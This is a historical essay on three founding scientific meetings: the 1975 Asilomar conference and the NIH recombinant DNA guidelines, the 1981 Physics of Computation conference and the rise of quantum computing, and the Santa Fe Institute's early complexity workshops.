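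If the researcher then isolated the gene and showed that it had a known, harmless function, the work could move to a low-risk laboratory with ordinary vectors. The organisers said that nobody should clone toxin genes yet. They also ruled out growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make something harmful.

These classes were partly guesswork, and the organisers called them interim. The working group on animal and plant DNA had put all such "shotgun" experiments in the highest of its three classes, but the final version put human DNA in the second highest of four. The organisers had no better data than the working group, but people could apply their rules before the data existed and change them afterwards.

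The organisers also listed what they needed to know: whether laboratory bacteria could survive outdoors or in an animal, whether added DNA would help or hinder the bacteria, and whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. They pointed out that molecular biologists did not usually do this kind of research and would need help from people who studied infections and microbial ecology.

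### The NIH guidelines

NIH spent a year turning the statement into guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. NIH's notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines gave each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. P1 required ordinary good practice, and P4 required a sealed laboratory with airlocks. EK1 meant using the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

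Biological and physical containment each reduce the risk of escape, and the reductions multiply. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so if someone spilled that much of an EK2 strain outdoors, about ten would survive. If the spill happened in a cabinet that let out one bacterium in a thousand, the expected number of survivors outside would be 0.01. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but a careless worker might both use the wrong strain and leave the cabinet open.

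At first the guidelines covered only NIH's own laboratories and the people it funded. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that other federal agencies later adopted the guidelines for their own researchers, but that the guidelines never had the force of law. NIH could enforce them by withholding funding. Members of Congress proposed several laws on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but none passed.

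NIH loosened its guidelines as evidence came in. Anderson and a colleague had already presented data at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the participants had little time to think about it. In 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that accidentally turning K-12 into a dangerous germ was not a serious hazard. NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978.

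Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that worried the participants. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, a 2025 editorial, calls the fears "greatly overstated". The clean record up to 1978 can't show whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary. The later record is more informative because researchers did far more cloning with much less containment. It suggests the danger was small, though nobody could have known this in 1975 without doing the research the statement called for.

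### What the meeting founded

Molecular biology and genetic engineering both existed before the Asilomar meeting. Molecular biology had its name, students and laboratories by the 1950s, and researchers had already cloned toad genes. Commercial interest also came before the conference, since Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the main technique in 1974. Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetics, calls Asilomar "ground zero" for the later boom in biotechnology, but the conference helped the industry mostly by ending a research pause that some of its organisers had called for.

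Biosafety is a better candidate for a new field, but laboratories had practised physical containment for years. The high-risk level was a type of facility designed for highly infectious germs, and the National Cancer Institute already had rules for tumour viruses. Two participants already ran offices there that dealt with biological hazards or environmental control. The systematic use of weakened organisms was newer, as was a way to assign containment to organisms that did not exist yet. Biologists took up problems from the meeting almost at once, and by May 1975 NIH was considering a programme of contracts to build and test safer bacteria. Once biologists had answered the most urgent questions about K-12, they had much less reason to go on, so the meeting's list of questions did not become the agenda of a large new field.

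The meeting's clearest product was a regulatory system, although the advisory committee came from the 1974 letter. Some regulation would probably have come without the conference, since other countries were also acting. A British working party published its report in January 1975, and the French government set up two committees after the letter. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European response, describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about eighty people discussed the hazards of genetic engineering. But the conference gave participants from over a dozen countries a common scheme, and American biologists got one run by their funder.

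NIH's advisory committee was still working in 1985, and by 1990 it was considering experiments that put engineered genes into patients. In 1996, twenty years after the first guidelines, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* recorded a proposal to abolish the committee. The rules remained in place after the urgency behind them had faded. *Money and murder*, an essay critical of the meeting, acknowledges that biosafety protocols from Asilomar are still in force in the United States.

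### What the organisers left out

The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), complained that they had excluded human genetic intervention and abuse of the research, and had focused "on the means, not the ends". *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that the earlier meeting, in 1973, did touch on the ethics of genetic engineering.

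The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) writes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. A discussion of weapons was very unlikely to have exposed them, but it might have made other people more suspicious. Cobb adds that Berg was horrified when he learned of the patent application a few weeks before the conference. If the public had known about it, the scientists' offer to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

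The public had no real part in the conference. Science for the People, an activist group that included several molecular biologists, sent an open letter saying that biologists could not regulate this research wisely on their own. The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky later suggested that the organisers could have asked public health, environmental and workers' organisations to take part, though he admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues.

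The best defence of the narrow agenda is that people who disagreed about whether anyone should alter genes at all could still agree on laboratory safety precautions. But this does not explain why so few participants had experience with infectious disease, a shortage that Anderson thought had seriously hampered the conference. Such experience was relevant even to the narrow question of safety, and more of it might have spared biologists some of the restrictions they later dropped.

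Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues more broadly that the meeting's legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which wins them freedom in the short run but has "engendered reactive distrust". Years of bitter arguments did follow in town meetings, courts and Congress. Some of these would have happened anyway once people heard about the research, and scientists might have lost more trust if they had said nothing. The National Library of Medicine's history concludes instead that the scientists' caution did much to calm the public. Neither side has measurements of trust from before and after the meeting.

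The scientists at Asilomar had feared rules made by outsiders, but such rules suited biotechnology companies around Boston. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology in the area, finds that academics resented local regulation but companies welcomed it, because the companies and their investors wanted predictable rules. Towns passed more such laws even as fears about the technology faded.

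### The 2025 anniversary

"Asilomar" became shorthand for scientists regulating themselves, and AI researchers met at the same site in 2017. Biologists returned in February 2025 with historians, artists, activists and policymakers. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the organising of the event, told the more than 300 guests that some people remember the 1975 meeting as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of research, and others as an elite's attempt to escape regulation.

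The criticism that research was disrupted needlessly is stronger against the guidelines than against the pause. The pause lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment, but the guidelines kept many researchers waiting for scarce high-containment laboratories until NIH relaxed the rules. The criticism that the biologists were trying to escape regulation is partly right, since fear of outside control helped produce the vote, but it is less fair about the outcome because they accepted stricter rules than they had before.

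In 2025 the organisers deliberately reversed many of the earlier choices. The programme included biological weapons, AI, the release of engineered organisms, and "mirror life". Mirror life refers to hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, against which people might have no defence. The organisers also invited young researchers and people from Indigenous communities. The participants could not agree on a single statement, or even on one for each of the five themes. Instead they wrote "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least 30 people had endorsed. Cobb noticed that, despite the much wider programme, nobody debated altering human embryos or doing research that makes viruses more dangerous.

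The contrast is some evidence that a narrow question makes quick agreement possible, but the later group was also twice as large and much more varied. The technology had changed too. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the work could be kept "under control" in 1975 because very few people could do it. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he doubts that a meeting like the first could happen again. He also now believes that researchers should not decide alone.

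## The 1981 Physics of Computation conference and quantum computing

The 1981 Physics of Computation conference changed very little for thirteen years, whereas the Asilomar conference six years earlier gave American biologists interim rules the day after they voted. IBM and MIT still celebrated the 1981 conference on its fortieth anniversary as a landmark in the history of quantum computing.

The conference met from 6 to 8 May 1981 at Endicott House, an MIT-owned mansion near Boston. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT organised it with Rolf Landauer of IBM. MIT's computer science laboratory, IBM, Xerox, the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded it. According to *The Birth of Quantum Computing* (2021), some 50 to 60 people came, including the physicists Richard Feynman, Freeman Dyson and John Wheeler and the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse. Charles Bennett,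 an IBM researcher, took the group photograph. In *Celebrating the 40-year anniversary of the Physics of Computation Conference* (2021), he recalled that nobody in it worked on the physics of computation as a day job and that few of them thought they were making history.

### Computing without waste heat

The organisers were mainly interested in the physical limits of ordinary computers. Landauer had shown in 1961 that a computer at room temperature must give off at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for every bit of information it loses. Ordinary circuits lose bits all the time. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 for three of its four possible input combinations, so nobody can work out the inputs from a 0.

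In 1973 Bennett showed that a computer could in theory do any calculation in reversible steps and so avoid this minimum. Fredkin designed a reversible gate with three inputs, which swaps the second and third if the first is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs, and engineers could build any digital circuit from such gates. In their paper *Conservative Logic*, Fredkin and Toffoli argued that a circuit could ideally run without dissipating any power internally. The practical benefit was remote, because even today's desktop computers use more than a million times Landauer's minimum.

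Paul Benioff, another physicist at the conference, had shown in 1980 how a quantum system could carry out the steps of an ordinary computer without losing energy. An isolated quantum system evolves reversibly, so it can compute only in reversible steps, and Bennett had shown that such steps are enough for any computation. But Benioff did not ask whether a quantum computer could be faster than an ordinary one.

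### Feynman's argument

Feynman at first refused to give a keynote speech on physics and computers. He told Fredkin that physics was about probability and that computer engineers had spent fifty years trying to make machines predictable. He then changed his mind, and in the published talk, *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982), he credited Fredkin with his entire interest in the subject. Fredkin had spent a year at Caltech in the mid-1970s, learning quantum mechanics from Feynman and teaching him about computers.

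Feynman wanted a computer that could simulate nature exactly without growing much faster than the system it simulated. Quantum mechanics makes this hard. Describing a particle with two possible states, up and down, takes two numbers called amplitudes, whose squared sizes give the probabilities of finding it in each state. Two particles have four combinations of states, so they need four amplitudes, and *n* particles generally need 2ⁿ. Lloyd (1996), in *Universal Quantum Simulators*, calculates that simulating 40 particles would require a computer to store about a trillion (2⁴⁰) amplitudes and use a table with 10²⁴ entries to calculate how they change over time. For 300 particles, the number of amplitudes is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

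A large number of possible outcomes does not by itself make a system hard to simulate. Three hundred coin tosses have 2³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, and anyone can simulate them by tossing 300 coins. Feynman saw this and asked whether an ordinary computer that made random choices could imitate quantum mechanics in the same way. He used an experiment with light to argue that it could not.

In the experiment, an atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and each passes through a crystal that sends it down one of two paths. If the two crystals are at the same angle, the photons always take the same path. If neither photon can affect the other, both must therefore leave the atom with the same predetermined path for every angle. The paths for angles 90° apart are always opposite, so the path must change in at least one of the three 30° steps between them. With two crystals set 30° apart, starting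 from a random angle, the photons can therefore take the same path at most two-thirds of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that they do so three-quarters of the time, and experiments confirm it.

Strictly, this rules out only ordinary simulations in which distant parts do not influence each other. A computer that keeps track of every amplitude still gets the right answer, but very slowly. Computer scientists believe that no shortcut works for every quantum system, but as of 2021 nobody had proved it.

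Feynman's solution was to build the computer from quantum parts, so that *n* particles in the machine could represent *n* particles in nature. He introduced this idea as "a side-remark" and asked his listeners to find a type of quantum machine that could simulate all the others. He thought the answer would be rather simple but said he hadn't worked it out. Fifteen years later, Lloyd published an answer for systems in which each particle interacts with only a few others.

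The Russian mathematician Yuri Manin had made the same point about exponential growth in a 1980 book, but hardly anyone in the West could read it. Feynman's talk was easier to find. Norman Margolus, one of Fredkin's doctoral students, recorded all the lectures, and the papers came out in 1982 in the *International Journal of Theoretical Physics*, the best peer-reviewed journal that would accept them, though not a leading one.

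### Thirteen quiet years

Feynman did little to promote his idea. He published a more detailed design for a quantum computer in 1985, and Hey (1999), in *Richard Feynman and computation*, reports that he lectured on computation at Caltech for most of the last decade of his life. But in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, Preskill (2021), a physicist who knew Feynman at Caltech, finds it "baffling" that those lectures never mention that a quantum computer could solve some problems far faster than an ordinary one.

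The British physicist David Deutsch took the next big step in 1985, when he gave the first precise definition of a universal quantum computer and asked whether it could be better at problems unrelated to quantum physics. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) describes his paper as a synthesis of Feynman's results and ideas Deutsch had been developing since the 1970s.

In 1992 Deutsch and Richard Jozsa found what *Quantum Algorithms, Architecture, and Error Correction* (2018) calls the first quantum algorithm to beat known ordinary ones. Suppose a program takes *n* bits and returns 0 or 1, and its user knows that it either always gives the same answer or gives each answer for exactly half of the inputs. A quantum computer can tell which by running the program once, while an ordinary computer may have to try one more than half of all 2ⁿ inputs to be certain. But an ordinary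 computer that tries twenty random inputs will be wrong only about once in 500,000 times, so this problem alone would not justify building a quantum computer.

Few people were interested in quantum computing in the early 1990s. The first successor to the 1981 Endicott House conference was a workshop in Dallas in October 1992, which its chairman called "long overdue". Another series of workshops, at the Villa Gualino in Turin, began with a handful of people. Even in autumn 1994, the Turin participants were "a pretty large fraction" of everyone in the world interested in quantum computing, according to DiVincenzo (2018), who was one of them. Chemists and physicists would have had uses for Feynman's simulator, but nobody had worked out a general way to program one, and no laboratory could build one.

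### Shor's algorithm

Peter Shor was in his last year as a student at Caltech when Feynman was preparing his talk, but he heard nothing about it. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), he writes that he did not see the paper until much later. He first heard of quantum information in the late 1980s, when Bennett came to Bell Laboratories to talk about using quantum effects to send secret messages. In 1992 Umesh Vazirani gave a talk there about a contrived problem on which quantum computers seemed to do better than classical ones, and Shor began looking for a real problem.

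Shor made no progress until he read a paper by Daniel Simon, who had found another contrived problem with a much bigger quantum advantage. Simon's method finds the hidden period of a function, which is the distance between its repetitions. Shor saw the paper only because he was on the programme committee of a computer science conference, which rejected it although he argued for it. In April 1994 he used periods to solve the discrete logarithm problem, on which some codes depend. A few days later he also had a method for factoring large numbers.

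For example, a period can be used to factor 15. Dividing the successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is four. Half the period is two, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers sometimes take a little more work at the end, and some starting numbers fail, but the idea is the same.

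If the number has hundreds of digits, the remainders can take so long to repeat that no ordinary computer could list them. A quantum computer can prepare a combination of a huge number of powers and calculate all their remainders together. Reading the result at that point would give only one remainder, chosen at random. Shor therefore added a Fourier transform, a step in which the amplitudes of most unhelpful results cancel out. A reading taken after this step is likely to reveal the period, and if it doesn't, the user can run the computation again.

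Much of the world's encryption relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Shor had shown that a quantum computer, if it worked perfectly, could factor them quickly, which mattered to governments and banks. His result left open whether ordinary computers could also do this, and whether anyone could build a quantum computer.

Shor's algorithm also gave other researchers a solved problem to copy and extend, which Feynman's talk had not. Alexei Kitaev, who was in Russia and could not get Shor's paper, worked out his own proof and, in doing so, developed a method that applies to other problems. Lov Grover, at Bell Laboratories, found a quantum algorithm that can search a million possibilities in about a thousand steps.

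### Correcting errors

Landauer, who helped organise the 1981 conference, raised the main objection to quantum computing at a meeting in May 1994. If a calculation takes a billion steps, each step has to be accurate to about one part in a billion, and experimental physicists thought this was impossible. Ordinary computers can protect data by keeping copies, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one disturbs it.

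Shor found a way round this in 1995. An ordinary computer can store 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, then correct a single error by majority vote. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. The quantum version of the code turns this into the same combination of 000 and 111, without making three copies of the qubit. The machine then checks whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third do, without measuring whether each is 0 or 1. If only the first pair disagrees, the first qubit must have flipped.

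Qubits also suffer from phase errors, which change the sign of one part of a qubit's combination of 0 and 1, and the three-qubit code makes these errors three times as likely. Shor knew an operation that turns phase errors into flips and back, so he could correct them the same way. He combined the two codes into one that spreads a single qubit over nine and corrects any error in one of the nine. He later learned that the physicist Asher Peres had published the three-qubit code in 1985.

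Correcting errors can introduce new ones. In 1996 Shor showed how to compute on encoded qubits without decoding them, and by the end of that year several groups had proved that a calculation can run for any length of time if the error rate is below some threshold. Suppose encoding changes an error rate of *p* to 1,000*p*². A rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 100,000. Encoding the encoded qubits again reduces it to 1 in 10 million, and a third round reduces it to 1 in 100 billion, which is low enough for a calculation of a billion steps. But if the rate starts at 1 in 500, the first round raises it to 1 in 250, and each further round raises it again.

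These results answered Landauer's objection in principle, provided that errors are rare enough and not too strongly correlated. Meeting those conditions was still a very hard engineering problem.

### Money and recruits

Physicists began to join the field within months of Shor's discovery. In the summer of 1994 Artur Ekert, a physicist at Oxford, explained Shor's algorithm to a conference of atomic physicists in Boulder, Colorado. In August the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran a workshop on quantum computing. Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, who had learned of the subject from Ekert, proposed using single charged atoms as qubits and presented the scheme in Turin that autumn.

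NIST already had such atoms in its experimental clocks. By July 1995 its clock researchers had a working two-qubit logic gate. NIST (2025) reports that other papers have cited their results more than 1,200 times. Also in the summer of 1995, a study for the Defense Department's research agency recommended a research programme on quantum computing. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, also began funding the field in the 1990s. Gil Herrera, the NSA's research director, said in 2024 that the agency had supported "hundreds if not thousands of PhD students" in quantum and related subjects, according to MeriTalk.

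In 1991, ten years after Endicott House, quantum computing had almost none of the signs of a field. By 2001 it had a name, regular meetings, doctoral students and government money. The Turin workshops had grown every year until they no longer fitted in the villa. Also in 2001, researchers factored 15 by running Shor's algorithm on a seven-qubit machine. In late 2013 the British government announced £270 million for quantum technology, including clocks and sensors as well as computers, according to *NSA pursues quantum technology* (2014). By 2025 some machines had more than 1,000 qubits, though NIST thought useful ones were still a long way off.

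### Did the 1981 meeting matter?

Once Shor had his algorithm, a field would almost certainly have formed even without the 1981 conference. Intelligence agencies had a reason to pay for research, and the first experimenters came from atomic clock research, which had developed independently of the conference. It is less clear whether Shor would have found the algorithm as early as 1994. He built on work by Simon and Vazirani, who were using the kind of machine Deutsch had defined, and Feynman had influenced Deutsch. This chain of influence is the best argument that the conference mattered, but Deutsch was already working on related ideas and might well have reached his model anyway.

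Bennett, the other link, brought quantum information to Shor's attention, and MIT Endicott House's *Like the information in a dream* repeats an IBM claim that Bennett's 2025 Turing Award stems partly from the conference. But he had published on reversible computing in 1973, and his work on quantum cryptography grew out of an idea his friend Stephen Wiesner had in the 1960s. Benioff had also published his first model before the conference.

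The meeting had modest effects for an event that *The Birth of Quantum Computing* calls the field's "proper birthplace". It put these people in touch with one another and got Feynman's argument into print. Some of them met again at its successors, and Shor spoke at the second of these in November 1994, a few days before he presented his paper to computer scientists. Designers of quantum algorithms still measure the size of a calculation by counting Toffoli gates, a type of reversible gate that Toffoli invented in 1980.

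The conference may have been more useful after 1994 than before. The historian Susannah Glickman wrote her doctoral thesis on why the United States spent so much on quantum computers before they existed. According to Crease's summary in *Why was so much spent on quantum computers before they even existed?*, backers warned that the country would fall behind, an argument that had already worked for semiconductors. Support from Feynman, Wheeler and other famous physicists also helped persuade officials to take the promises seriously. Glickman was startled by how carefully quantum researchers document their own history, and warned that this can hide dead ends. Bennett describes the 1981 conference as an "anchor point" for people who want to give the field a history and legitimacy.

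## The Santa Fe Institute's founding workshops, 1984–1987

The founders of the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico set out to build a new kind of university and settled on its subject, complexity, only after they had begun. The physicists who met at Endicott House, by contrast, already had a subject but founded no institution to pursue it.

The idea for the institute came from George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. German's *Conception to birth*, the institute's own account of its early years, says that Cowan joined the White House Science Council in the early 1980s and found that politics counted for much more there than science. He decided that natural scientists should learn to study human affairs. In 1982 he began weekly discussions with senior colleagues at Los Alamos. They came to want an institute that would award doctorates and have no departments, but each had a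 favourite topic for it.

Philip Anderson (1992), a Nobel laureate in physics who later helped to run the institute, explains the group's reasoning in *Complexity II*. He thought most scientific revolutions happen between established subjects. Radio astronomy and molecular biology, for example, began in places that gave people more freedom, such as Bell Laboratories and the Rockefeller Institute, rather than in university departments devoted to them. The founders wanted to create another such place.

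### People before topics

By the summer of 1984 the founders had a post office box and a legal name, the Rio Grande Institute, but no audience. They used that name because a local treatment centre for alcoholics was already called the Santa Fe Institute, a name Cowan later bought for $5,000. Herbert Anderson, another Los Alamos physicist, suggested inviting the best scientists they could find and asking what interested them. "We were picking the people, not the topics," Cowan wrote.

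Murray Gell-Mann, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles, telephoned many of the guests himself, including people in distant fields who he assumed had never heard of him. The organisers expected most to refuse, but about 90 per cent accepted, so they held two workshops instead of one. *Original Foreword to the 1988 edition of Emerging Syntheses in Science* (Pines, 1988) gives the dates as 5–6 October and 10–11 November 1984. About 60 guests took part, and the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation gave $50,000.

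Gell-Mann opened each workshop by describing the institute. He wanted it to look for "emerging syntheses", meaning ideas that connect many separate findings, as plate tectonics had done in geology. The guests then talked about their own subjects. The first scientific chapter of the proceedings, *Emerging Syntheses in Science*, presents the mathematics of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, as a link between physics and biology.

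Stephen Wolfram, a 25-year-old physicist, was the youngest guest at the first workshop. In *My Part in an Origin Story*, he remembers a couple of dozen men, mostly in their sixties, discussing how to organise a great university. He lost patience and asked what they would do if they raised only a few million dollars instead of two billion. Cowan asked what he would suggest, and later that day Wolfram proposed that the institute concentrate on "complex systems theory".

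Wolfram had been studying cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that sets a cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are only 2⁸, or 256, such rules. Most produce dull patterns, but a few turn a single black cell into a pattern that looks random. Wolfram thought that if such simple rules could produce complicated behaviour, there might be a general theory of how complexity arises in fluids, brains or traffic.

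Wolfram believes he started people talking about complexity as a subject in itself, but the invitation he received in July 1984 already mentioned "highly complex, interactive systems". In a 1997 Web of Stories interview, *Research and study at Santa Fe. The founding workshops*, Gell-Mann recalled that nobody had fixed a topic beforehand and that he was surprised by how much the talks had in common. Most were about simplicity and complexity, and many were about evolution, learning and adaptation. Both memories could be right, since Wolfram may have named something others were already noticing.

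*Complexity sciences*, Li Vigni's sociological study drawing on 198 interviews and the institute's archives, gives a less flattering reason for the choice. Some founders had wanted to study artificial intelligence, others cognition or the life sciences, and the idea of a complex system was vague enough to include nearly all of these subjects. The Dartmouth organisers had also started from a very broad statement, but everyone who accepted it wanted to make a machine do something. At Santa Fe, a physicist and an archaeologist could agree that their systems were complex without sharing a task.

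### Hopes and budgets

Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million. According to a 1984 vision statement, the institute would need about $250 million within a few years, which would provide $10 million a year if it could spend 4 per cent annually. Its whole budget was $83,000 in 1985 and $97,000 in 1986. Most gifts were between $1,000 and $5,000, and many came from board members.

Personal contacts saved the institute. The head of research at the Department of Energy, whom Cowan knew from the White House council, arranged $250,000 a year for four years. Erich Bloch, the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), visited in 1986 and promised nothing during the day. At a dinner for Bloch that evening, hosted by the physicist David Pines, one of the founders, a former governor of New Mexico asked him how his agency could support anything new if experts judged only proposals from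 their own fields. Bloch then matched the Energy Department's money. The bank Citicorp became the third large supporter, for reasons more closely tied to the institute's research.

The endowment never came, and in the early 1990s the founders gave up on the graduate university. In *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, Li Vigni (2025) argues that the shortage of money also shaped the science. Some founders had imagined a huge campus with laboratories for every discipline, but the institute could afford only a modest building in a residential area, where neighbours and the city opposed any hazardous equipment. Its scientists therefore worked with little more than computers.

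Money is only part of the explanation. At the end of the second workshop, when Cowan still expected to raise a fortune, he had said that the institute would focus mainly on theory, with limited experiments. Several founders had also used computers in weapons research since the 1940s and wanted them to be central to the new institute. The lack of money probably limited the institute's size more than it affected the kind of research done there.

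### Strings, networks and economics

The founders had too little money to hire a faculty, so they held as many trial workshops as they could. In 1985 Gell-Mann and a colleague led one on superstrings, the theory that elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. The participants were enthusiastic, and one thanked the organisers in a published paper, but the institute did not continue with the subject. Pines thought it too narrow. Superstring theorists also already had physics departments to work in, so they had little need for an interdisciplinary institute.

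The founders expected more from research networks. At the end of the 1984 workshops, Cowan announced that groups of scientists in different places would work together on perhaps three questions at first, keeping in touch through meetings, computer links and student exchanges. The institute convened small groups on immunology, the movement of proteins, artificial intelligence, cognition, and patterns that look the same at every scale. In September 1987 it held a workshop on computational approaches to evolution, which its leaders hoped would start a major network. "We tried, but we never got there," Pines said of the whole effort.

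In 1992 Anderson described immunology as a continuing interest, so the failure was not complete. But that work had a base at Los Alamos, about half an hour away, where Alan Perelson and others were already paid to do it. Most members of the other networks had full-time jobs elsewhere, and nobody was employed to keep those networks going.

The economics workshop grew out of Citicorp's losses on heavy lending to Latin American countries that could not repay. John Reed, the bank's head, wanted to know why its economists had not foreseen them. In 1986 he met Robert McCormick Adams, an archaeologist who ran the Smithsonian Institution and sat on the Santa Fe board. After a one-day trial meeting that August, Reed agreed to pay for a full workshop. In 1987 ten economists and ten natural scientists met for two weeks under Philip Anderson and Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics. Reed then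 committed $1 million over four years to a research programme. W. Brian Arthur, an economist from Stanford, moved to Santa Fe to lead it and became the institute's first resident fellow.

The economics workshop differed from the institute's other meetings in that someone outside science wanted an answer and was willing to pay for several years of research. Half the participants were economists, whose discipline the other half hoped to change, and Arrow, who was as respected as any economist alive, had chosen them. Arthur also had a salary and an office to continue the work after the two weeks ended. Length alone can't explain why the workshop led to a programme, because the institute's two-week workshop on complex adaptive systems in 1986 had brought in people who stayed involved for decades but no comparable grant. Eminent organisers can't explain it either, since Gell-Mann had led the superstring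 meeting.

These advantages occurred together, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered. Reed's interest might well have kept some programme going even if the workshop had been dull.

### Increasing returns

Arthur also arrived with a problem he had been working on since 1979. Economists usually assumed diminishing returns. As miners dig deeper, for example, each extra tonne of coal costs more, so coal loses some customers to other fuels and the market settles into a stable balance. In a profile in the Santa Fe Institute's tenth-anniversary bulletin (1994), Arthur says that high-technology products behave the opposite way. The first disk of Microsoft Windows cost $50 million and the second cost $10. At those costs, a company that sells a million copies spends about $60 on each, and one that sells ten million spends about $15. If both charge $20, the larger company makes a profit and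 the smaller one loses about $40 a copy.

Products can also become more useful as more people own them, which can lead to what Arthur called lock-in. His example was the contest between two video formats, VHS and Beta. Once rental shops stocked only VHS, even a customer who thought Beta was better had no reason to buy it.

A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows how the better product can lose. Suppose half the buyers think Beta is worth 11 and VHS 8, while the other half think VHS is worth 10 and Beta 9. Each machine already sold makes its format worth 0.1 more to everyone. Buyers arrive in random order and at first choose their own favourite, so the lead drifts back and forth. If Beta gets more than 10 machines ahead, VHS fans start buying it too. If VHS gets more than 30 ahead, Beta fans start buying VHS. In either case, every later buyer chooses the leading format.

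VHS therefore wins if it gets 31 ahead before it falls 11 behind. In a series of fair coin tosses, the chance of this is 11/(11 + 31), or about 26 per cent. Beta is worth more on average, but it loses that often because of who happened to come to the shop first. An economist who knew everybody's tastes and the price of every machine still could not predict the winner.

The real contest between VHS and Beta is less convincing than the model, because early VHS tapes recorded for longer than Beta tapes, and many buyers may have cared more about that than about picture quality. But the reasoning is easy to reuse, and Arthur applied it to the victory of petrol cars over steam cars and even to presidential primaries.

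Arthur already had this idea before the workshop, but he found allies there. His doctorate was in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, and Arrow thought some economists had resisted his work simply because "he didn't belong to the Guild". At Santa Fe he also met John Holland, a computer scientist from Michigan who wrote programs that improve by a process like evolution. Each of Holland's simulated agents follows if-then rules. Rules that lead to good results gain strength, and new rules, assembled from parts of the old ones, replace those that do badly.

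Arthur, Holland and two colleagues used such agents to build an artificial stock market. About a hundred agents could buy shares, sell them or put money in the bank. They began with no knowledge and learned from patterns in the prices that their own trading produced. Bubbles and crashes appeared, although nobody had programmed them. In one experiment the researchers removed the three most successful traders, let the market run for a day or two, and put them back. The three then generally did badly, because the other traders had changed in the meantime. Standard theory assumes that investors are perfectly rational, and it has trouble describing a market in which the best strategy keeps changing.

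### Artificial life

Also in 1987, Christopher Langton held the first workshop on artificial life, the attempt to study life by building things that behave as if they were alive. Langton, a computer scientist, went further than most participants. He said that if simulated molecules organised themselves into things that ate, reproduced and evolved, he would consider those things alive. According to Anderson, Langton gave prizes at the meetings for the best artificial animals and plants, like those at a farm show for children.

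Artificial life soon looked more like a separate field than the economics programme did. By 1994 it had a name and its own journal, and had held four conferences. It didn't need a sponsor like Reed, because anyone with a computer could program a small artificial world and show it to others. This made it easy to recruit newcomers, as the Logic Theorist had done for artificial intelligence.

A simulated creature is much harder to judge than a proof from the Logic Theorist, which is either valid or not. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith twice spent a week at Santa Fe and concluded that artificial life was "basically a fact-free science". He said that on his last visit he was the only person to mention a fact. Even Stuart Kauffman, a former student of his and one of the most ambitious people in the field, said he could not always tell where science ended and "really neat computer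 games" began. Artificial life had a conference and a journal before its researchers agreed on what would count as a result. Kuhn had this possibility in mind when he warned that journals could be misleading.

### Thirty-one definitions

In the *Scientific American* article *From Complexity to Perplexity*, the journalist Horgan (1995) reported these complaints and extended them to the whole institute. The institute then had a $5 million budget, six full-time researchers, about 50 affiliated scientists elsewhere and much admiring press coverage. Horgan found that its members couldn't say what complexity was. The physicist Seth Lloyd had compiled at least 31 definitions of it.

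One definition measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short program can print "ab" a million times, so that text is simple. A million letters typed at random have no pattern, so the program has to contain nearly the whole text. By this definition, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of a novel, which is the reverse of what most people at Santa Fe meant. Langton and the physicist Norman Packard thought that complex things appear at "the edge of chaos", between rigid order and randomness, and that cellular automata compute best there. Two other Santa Fe researchers, James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell, ran their own experiments and could not confirm it.

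Horgan also criticized the hope for a single theory of all complex systems. The best candidate came from the physicist Per Bak, who studied sandpiles. As grains fall on a pile, it reaches a state in which avalanches of every size occur, and their number falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size. For example, a pile might have 1,000 avalanches of about 10 grains, 100 of about 100 grains and 10 of about 1,000. Earthquakes, extinctions and stock-market movements show similar patterns, and Bak concluded that they must have a common explanation.

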